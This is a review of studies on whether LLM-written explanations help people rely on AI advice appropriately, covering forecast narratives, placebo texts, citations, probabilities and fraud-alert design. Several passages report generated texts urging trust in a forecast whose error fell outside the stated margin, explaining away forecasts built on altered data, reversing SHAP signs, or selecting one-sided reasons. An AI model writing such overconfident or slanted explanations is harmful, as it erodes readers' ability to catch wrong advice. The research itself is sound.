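A written explanation can make readers more confident in a decision without making the decision better. Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments to test for this effect and to see whether attribution narratives about a household's weekly electricity consumption help readers in practice. In an earlier study, an LLM judge had rated narratives from the same system above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and clarity.

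GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also answered as readers, in place of human participants. They were instructed to respond as someone with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments across 60 forecasts, almost all with a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

### Five tasks for simulated readers

In the basic task, readers estimated whether a forecast was off by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or more. They saw the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP values and the model's usual error, with or without a narrative. A second experiment repeated this task and added a placebo text.

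Another task tested whether the reader understood the model. The researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the reader predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. In a learning task, the reader studied five earlier weeks and their outcomes, with or without narratives, then estimated the error of a new forecast that had no narrative.

For the last task, the researchers replaced the previous weeks' consumption with implausible values, which in winter were far below anything in the data and in summer far above. The reader had to say whether the resulting forecast was reliable.

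| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Estimate the error (placebo experiment) | 45.0% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Estimate the error after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| Spot a forecast based on altered data | 30.0% | 15.0% | – |

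None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narratives were not useful for these tasks, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. In the learning task, the 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from a quarter lower with narratives to more than four times higher. The researchers had also decided to call an effect practically zero only if at least 95% of the estimated probability lay in a narrow band around no effect. The second, third and fourth rows did not meet this standard, with 35%, 28% and 13%.

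The error-estimation tasks were also too hard to reveal much, because a good explanation may look no more useful than a bad one if readers can't do the task at all. A reader who always answered "5–15%" would have beaten the simulated readers in all three tasks, with or without narratives. The instructions for the first two may have contributed to the poor results, because they told the readers not to default to a "safe" middle answer.

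The small drop in the first row occurs because more answers lacked a readable confidence rating when there was a narrative (16%) than when there was not (11%). All of these answers counted as wrong, usually because they also lacked a valid estimate. Among the remaining answers, accuracy was 46.5% with a narrative and 46.7% without.

One result in the narratives' favour is that, when readers predicted the effect of changed inputs, their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy if they had a narrative. With a narrative, they were right in 24% of answers with a confidence of 3 and 71% of those with a confidence of 5. Without one, the figures were 41% and 56%. One test found this difference significant (p = 0.019) and another did not (p = 0.095).

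### The placebo test

The placebo was a narrative about a different week's forecast. It had the style and vocabulary of a real one, but its account of the inputs did not apply to the forecast on screen. For the €1,840 card payment, the equivalent would be a well-written explanation of another customer's alert. The placebo should raise confidence about as much as the real narrative if readers respond to the presence of fluent text, but not if they respond to what the narrative tells them about the case.

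| | No narrative | Real narrative | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| Confidence, both | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Correct, both | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |

The real narrative raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), and the placebo's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence.

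The data fit that explanation, but they are also consistent with content having an effect. In the statistical model, the real narrative roughly tripled the odds of a higher confidence rating and the placebo roughly doubled them. The lack of a detected difference between the two does not show that their effects are equal. On average, DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose three times as much with the real narrative as with the placebo, while GPT-4o's rose only with the placebo.

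The first experiment gives less support than the researchers suggest to the idea that a narrative raises readers' confidence. Adding SHAP values and error figures to the bare inputs raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the narrative as well raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant (p = 0.62).

The placebo also kept some valid information, because the prompt for every narrative included the same figures for the forecasting model's general accuracy, which remain true whichever week the text describes. The prompt also included an instruction to explain how much confidence the forecast deserved. In the published example, GPT-4o ended with "You can reasonably trust the prediction; consider a ±25 kWh margin". The forecast was 175 kWh and the household used 208 kWh, so the error of 33 kWh was well outside that margin. If a placebo contained similar advice,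 it could raise confidence by telling readers to trust the forecast, whether or not the prose was fluent. A cleaner placebo would leave out both the accuracy figures and the advice.

### When the forecast rests on bad data

The clearest effect came from the forecasts based on altered data. The readers called 30% of them unreliable when there was no narrative, but only 15% when there was one. The predictive model had processed the false values as usual, and the language models had then explained its output as they would any other. The narratives could therefore be faithful to their source data and still give a sensible-sounding explanation for a bad forecast.

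Nearly all of this effect came from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o hardly ever called a forecast unreliable:

| Share called unreliable | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data, DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 29% |
| Altered data, GPT-4o | 5% | 1% |
| Normal data, DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 3% |
| Normal data, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 also raised fewer false alarms when it had a narrative. The narratives seem to have made it more likely to accept any forecast, while its ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones barely changed. The standard measure d′ separates that ability from a general tendency to say yes or no. DeepSeek-R1's percentages give a d′ of about 1.4 without narratives and 1.3 with them.

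The harm still matters in practice where a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in fraud and security work. But its cause is uncertain. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narratives made the odd inputs seem reasonable. The advice to trust the forecast could have had the same effect, and this experiment had no placebo to separate the two. With or without a narrative, readers who accepted a forecast based on altered data were more confident than those who caught the problem.

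### What simulated readers can show about people

The 2,730 judgments come from only two language models acting as readers, each answering many times, so they measure how those two models respond to a set of prompts and are weak evidence of how much readers in general differ. Simulated readers are still useful for trying out an experiment cheaply and for finding texts that might mislead. Their judgments are also direct evidence when the next reader is a language model, as in the fraud system where one call to GPT-4o judges a report that another call wrote.

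Simulated readers are a poor guide to the size of an effect on people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared them with published results from 50 people. Each person saw a question and the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. People relied on about 87% of answers that began confidently ("I'm certain it's") and 9% of those that began with doubt ("I'm not sure it's").

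The closest of the simulated readers, Mistral Small, relied on 43% and 11%. It got the direction right, but the effect was less than half as large. Another model, Phi-3.5 mini, relied on 77% of the doubtful answers, and the smallest never relied on any answer. Across all conditions, even Mistral Small was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and newer models might do better, but that would have to be tested by the same comparison with people.

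Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might sway people even more than it swayed their simulated readers. In the dermatology study, written reasons made lay people lose more accuracy when the AI was wrong, which gives some reason for concern. However, those reasons supported a particular diagnosis, so the study doesn't show the effect of fluency alone.

### A placebo test with people

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a placebo test with 189 people recruited online. Participants practised choosing the best age to start claiming a US state pension, then did ten more cases without help. During practice, one group got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another group got empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got none.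 The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had read placebo explanations and 2.9 for those who had read none. The difference between the useful and placebo groups was significant. Yet these two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was almost unrelated to how well people did.

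However, the group that got placebo explanations was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group that got none, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Experts may be harder to satisfy, since the three fraud analysts described earlier rated their placebo explanations poorly.

### Charts with and without generated text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants seven charts that explain predictions, including a SHAP plot for one patient's risk of dying and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent language model. With the written explanation, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven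 charts.

These are perceptions, each measured with a single question. The study did not test whether participants had understood the charts, could spot a wrong explanation or would act on a prediction. Its results also don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

The time participants spent on the page is a reason for doubt. The largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, was for the circuit board. Its explanation was about 200 words long, but the median participant spent only 15 seconds on the page, including the time to answer. Most participants can't have read it all. They may have picked out the one fact they needed, such as that yellow marks the areas that mattered most, or felt better informed simply because an explanation was there. In an earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, participants spent about twice as long on pages with text as on those without. Their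 gains were only slightly larger (0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust).

The texts also contained favourable information that the charts did not. The model was prompted to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and according to the circuit-board text, heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Readers could reasonably trust a system more after learning this, but the increase would then come from the added fact rather than from a clearer explanation of the chart.

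In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust. People may have trusted the predictions more because they understood them. But they gave both ratings one after the other, so anything that made them like the page more would have raised both. Truss and colleagues also mention a possible "illusion" of understanding.

Higher trust could matter if it leads people to check less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), higher trust was correlated with slightly less use of the underlying evidence, but this doesn't show that raising trust would reduce checking.

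High trust ratings can also accompany accurate decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants who saw generated explanations gave the highest ratings for trust and understanding. They were also the most accurate, at 72.5% compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and the best at recovering from the AI's wrong answers. Unlike a fraud alert, which may omit a crucial fact, an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument.

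### Experts and lay people rate the same texts

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI specialists and eleven lay people to compare and rate two answers to each of 20 questions about credit and diabetes predictions. One answer came from a template and the other was written by an OpenAI model. The specialists knew about AI and explanation methods, but not necessarily about lending or medicine.

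| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Lay people: template | Lay people: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the generated answers as clearly less correct than the templates. Lay people rated them as slightly more correct, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so the safer conclusion is that lay people did not notice the problem the experts saw.

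The gap was widest for answers about SHAP values. The researchers had flipped the axis of the SHAP charts so that a positive bar always meant a push towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes used the usual meaning and reversed a feature's effect. Lay people also rated these answers as less correct on average than the templates, though the difference was not significant, and they still preferred them overall. Experts found the generated answers as a whole more useful than the templates, despite rating them as less correct. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, so some of the preference may be for better writing.

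The experts' ratings are also an unreliable count of errors. Even among the three experts who agreed most, agreement on factual correctness was close to zero (0.02, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was somewhat higher for the SHAP answers, at 0.30, but there were only five such answers, and a technical fault kept some raters from seeing the SHAP charts. Using code to compare each stated sign with the SHAP values would have shown how many answers were wrong.

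### Surveys and lay testers

If the bank asks its investigators whether they like the new alert texts, Shymanski and colleagues' results suggest that an empty text could score as well as a useful one. Feustel and colleagues' results suggest that a text with reversed signs could still be rated the most useful. Ratings might also favour longer texts. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer (a correlation of 0.46) or harder to read. The highest-rated kind of explanation described user preferences and system functions that could not have been factually correct, although its lead over the next few kinds was small. LLM judges also tended to rate long and difficult text higher, so replacing the people with a language model would not remove the bias.

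Lay testers can tell the bank whether a sentence is clear, but they often lack the knowledge to notice that it is wrong. They may also overstate the benefit to investigators. In the study by Truss and colleagues, perceived understanding and trust rose most among people who had seldom used explanation tools, so investigators who read such alerts all day might gain much less.

The bank would learn more from questions with a right answer. After investigators read an alert, it could ask them whether the account's age raised or lowered the score. If it gave some of them a version that stated the opposite effect, it could compare how many noticed the error with how highly they rated the text.

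## Citations, warnings and other aids to appropriate reliance

Designers add citations, probabilities and warnings to AI advice so that readers will accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An aid that makes readers more willing to accept any advice leads them to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. If most of the advice is right, average accuracy still goes up, so the average doesn't show the added errors. Schemmer and colleagues therefore measure acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice separately.

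### Two rates in place of one accuracy score

A fraud score above the threshold can count as advice to block the card. Suppose a thief is using the card and the investigator at first means to release the payment. Relative AI reliance is the share of such initially wrong readers who adopt the correct advice. In the furniture case the payment is genuine, so the advice is wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right readers who keep their answer against wrong advice, here by releasing the payment anyway. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

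**Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice**

**Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice**

A reader who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and a reader who never changes an answer scores the reverse. To score well on both, a reader has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

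That is not always possible. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors are random, with no pattern a person could recognize, it is best to follow either the person or the system, whichever is right more often. Low self-reliance may then mean that nothing in the case could have warned the reader. The furniture purchase comes close to this.

### Physicians and their citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied both rates to CORA, a system that searches medical texts, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported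 that answer, and kept or changed their own.

Over the 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. CORA was right in 171 of the cases in which the physician's first answer was wrong, so relative AI reliance was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%. CORA was wrong in 48 of the cases in which the physician's first answer was right. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of those 48 cases, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

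Those 48 cases account for only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians gave up. In the other six, by subtraction, CORA had agreed with the physician, who still changed to a wrong answer. Neither rate includes such cases. Raees and Papangelis found a measure that does include them, the "dominance view", in two of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always adopting its answer.

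The results look very different once the cases are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | All cases | A source seemed to support the advice | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

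Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues argue that a source can cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact that would settle the question. Such a source may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified.

The 92% in the last column is less impressive than it seems, because physicians who saw no support rarely changed their answers. They therefore also missed 33 of the 50 chances to correct a mistake. Apparent support made physicians much more likely to switch, whether CORA was right or wrong, but it was a weak reason to do so. Among the disagreements where either CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right in 84% of those with apparent support and 67% of those without.

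The study also cannot show that the citations caused the switching. It did not randomize which answers had good sources, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer. They might have rated the sources leniently if the answer had already persuaded them, or harshly if they were sure of their own. The self-reliance figures also come from very small groups, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

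The study had no group without citations and no group that only reconsidered the question, so the overall gain in accuracy could have several causes. Chanda and colleagues propose a trial that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the subject, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

The sources in this study were clinical guidelines and a textbook, which a physician has to interpret. An investigator who follows a link from "€1,840" to the payment record has much less to interpret. But a link from "possible account takeover" to the line recording a new device would pose the same problem as CORA's citations, because the line is relevant but doesn't prove that anyone took over the account.

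Other kinds of explanation have produced a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without one.

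### Linking each claim to its evidence

CORA's users had to rate every source before they could continue. Without such a requirement, experts may not check the sources. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), only one of ten experts checked a system's citations without first coming across a mistake.

One way to make checking easier is to link smaller pieces of text. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI answer and its scientific source papers into single claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that have no support in the papers. It also lists claims from the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations cannot show.

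Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two drafts about missions to Mars written by a language model, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using ordinary citations, a moderate and statistically significant difference (d = 0.44).

PaperTrail hardly changed how much people edited the drafts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of a draft's wording survived, with 1 meaning no edits. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, and the difference was not significant. People who trusted the model more also edited less when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but not when they had PaperTrail.

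Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, far more time than a fraud investigator has, and over half still mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail slow and cluttered, and rated it less usable than the ordinary citations.

Another weakness is that the measure of reliance gives the same score to a researcher who checks every claim and finds nothing wrong and to one who never reads the draft. So the study shows that people did not rewrite more, but it does not show whether they kept the right sentences. With 26 people, it could also have missed a modest effect.

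### Passages to read or an explanation to accept

Readers given source passages have to judge for themselves whether an answer is right, whereas a generated explanation includes a judgement. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 162 members of the US public. Each person checked 15 AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had only an explanation written by a language model.

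| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated from the rows above) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who read the explanation took little more than half the time. However, they accepted almost every right answer and well over half of the wrong ones. Their confidence in their judgements was no different from that of the other groups.

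Participants' beliefs about what they were reading may explain part of this. The instructions described the explanation as a different AI's assessment of whether the answer was correct. In fact, the prompt told the language model to justify the answer, although the model sometimes objected to a wrong one. Trusting an apparently independent check is reasonable. Participants in this group also could not open the article, so the experiment does not show how people respond to an explanation when they also have the source.

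When answers were lists or summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given the explanation, and somewhat more accurate than those given paragraphs. Searching with the answer's wording is also unlikely to reveal what the answer omits. For example, if an alert leaves out the account's age, the passages that best match the alert will probably leave it out too.

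*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who trusted the AI system more also used its explanations slightly more often (r = 0.26). Irons and colleagues call for repeating their own experiment with experts, who know their material better and have more at stake.

### Probabilities and answers revealed in stages

A list of probabilities shows how much probability the model gives its answer compared with the alternatives, without arguing for that answer. The reader decides when to examine it more closely. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the source of the law-school test results described earlier, also tested this format. All participants in its three experiments were university students from scientific and technical fields.

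In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing shape. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Students working alone solved 24.6%, and those with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Showing probabilities, written explanations or heat maps with the AI's answer did not lead to significantly different results from showing the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right solution 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations. These differences among formats narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the probabilities and explanations came from different models, so the format may not be the cause.

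The order was reversed on the law-school questions, where the 20 students who read explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. ChatGPT-5 had often given very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the students who saw them had little warning of its errors.

In another experiment, 27 students answered a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after seeing each one.

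| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer improved accuracy without affecting confidence, and the explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy. The same people went through every stage, so the study separates the two effects more cleanly than a comparison between groups would, though its sample is small.

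Students who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it when the AI disagreed. Those with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. Confidence therefore helps people keep correct answers, but it also makes them less likely to correct wrong ones.

### Choosing which reasons to show

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used tabular data, so its experiments are a closer match for a fraud alert. Online workers read profiles with seven or eight features and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. The workers also saw a predictive model's answer, and GPT-4 wrote a short text on how each feature might have contributed to it. GPT-4 had no feature attributions, so its text was a guess at how the model had reached its answer.

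Neither showing all the texts at once nor showing them one by one in random order made a significant difference to accuracy or reliance in the income task (134 people) or the reoffending task (150 people).

Li and colleagues then wrote an algorithm to select the texts. It estimates what the person would decide alone and combines this with the model's prediction to get a target decision. It then uses data on earlier readers to pick the texts most likely to move the person towards that target, and stops when another text would not help. In new experiments with 447 and 397 people, the selected texts reduced over-reliance on both tasks compared with every other form of AI support. Compared with showing only the prediction, they significantly improved accuracy on the income task but not on the reoffending task.

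People read fewer texts this way, about three instead of five for each income profile. When a further experiment held the number of texts equal, the selected texts still led to higher accuracy than texts chosen at random or by feature importance.

The method works by being one-sided. On the income task, 64% of the selected texts supported the model's prediction when the target agreed with it, and only 11% did when the target differed. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to steer decisions against particular groups. Even when used with good intentions, the method conflicts with coverage. An alert might omit the account's age because that fact could lead the investigator away from the target, and if the target was wrong, the investigator would be unlikely to notice.

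### Telling readers about a model's limits

A general statement of what a model does badly requires the most effort from readers, who have to remember it and recognize when it applies. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested such a statement in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), with 418 UK adults who judged an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. During the introduction, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the assessment, even though the lesion was the same. Four other groups got less information or different examples.

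The statement had no reliable effect on general trust in the system. It affected ratings of individual assessments, but only in some comparisons and on some measures. Ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the set of images people saw mattered more than the introduction. In their analysis, the images explained about 31–33% of the variation in how far individual ratings were from the system's actual performance, and the introduction explained only another 3%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the system's performance varied between sets, so the distance would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The images explained 6–7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%.

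Each assessment also came with a reliability score, which was low when an image was unlike those the model had learned from. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. This kind of warning applies to the case at hand and doesn't rely on memory. Every group saw the reliability scores, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped. The study also measured trust rather than whether people acted on the assessments.

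### Applying the aids to a fraud alert

Three of these ideas carry over to a data summary: links from figures to cells, warnings about unusual inputs, and a record of the expert's first judgement. The bank could build the links like this:

| Phrase in the alert | What the link opens |
|---|---|
| "€1,840" | the amount in the payment record |
| "20 times the customer's average" | both amounts, the period the average covers, and the division |
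| "raised the score most" | the feature attributions in order |
| "possible account takeover" | nothing, so the phrase has no link |

The closest test is in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023). In its method, SymGen, a language model writes references to fields in the source data where the values should go, so each value in the finished text links back to its field. With these links, people checked a text in 1.98 minutes instead of 2.50, about a fifth less time, and found the task easier. The links don't guarantee that the model chose the right field, which is why the second row of the table includes the period.

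Experts have tested links to scientific papers in PaperTrail and to medical texts in CORA. The idea that linking figures to table cells would help an expert make a decision is an inference from those studies and from SymGen. Links also don't show readers what the text omits. The bank could list the important fields that the text does not mention, such as the account's age, as PaperTrail does, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not test that feature separately.

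Warnings about unusual inputs should appear outside the prose, because a fluent narrative can make a bad input look normal, as it seems to have done for the simulated readers of electricity forecasts. Ordinary code should produce the warning in fixed words, so that the language model can't soften it or explain it away. In fraud work, the bank has to distinguish a payment that is unusual for the customer from an input that is unusual for the fraud model. A payment of 20 times the average is unusual for the customer, which is why there is an alert. The warning should tell investigators that the case is unlike those the model was built on or that its data is incomplete, for instance because the average of €92 is based on only two payments. If it appeared on every large payment, investigators would soon ignore it.

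None of these studies tested such a warning with experts, so this design is also an inference. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Raees and Papangelis report that showing an AI system's uncertainty was among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on one experiment.

There is more support for asking people to record their own judgement first. Raees and Papangelis classify "cognitive forcing" as helpful, a category that includes making people commit to an answer before they see the advice, but most participants in the experiments they reviewed were lay people. The results for experts are weaker. In the dermatology study, physicians were about equally accurate whether they made their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's answer. All of CORA's users answered first, but when the advice was wrong, they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers.

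The stronger reason to record first judgements is that both rates depend on them. To limit the extra time, investigators could record them for only a random sample of alerts. The sample would still have to be large, because only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study (6.5%) contributed to relative self-reliance. At that rate, the bank would need about 1,500 alerts to collect 100 such cases, and it would have to find out afterwards which payments were fraudulent.
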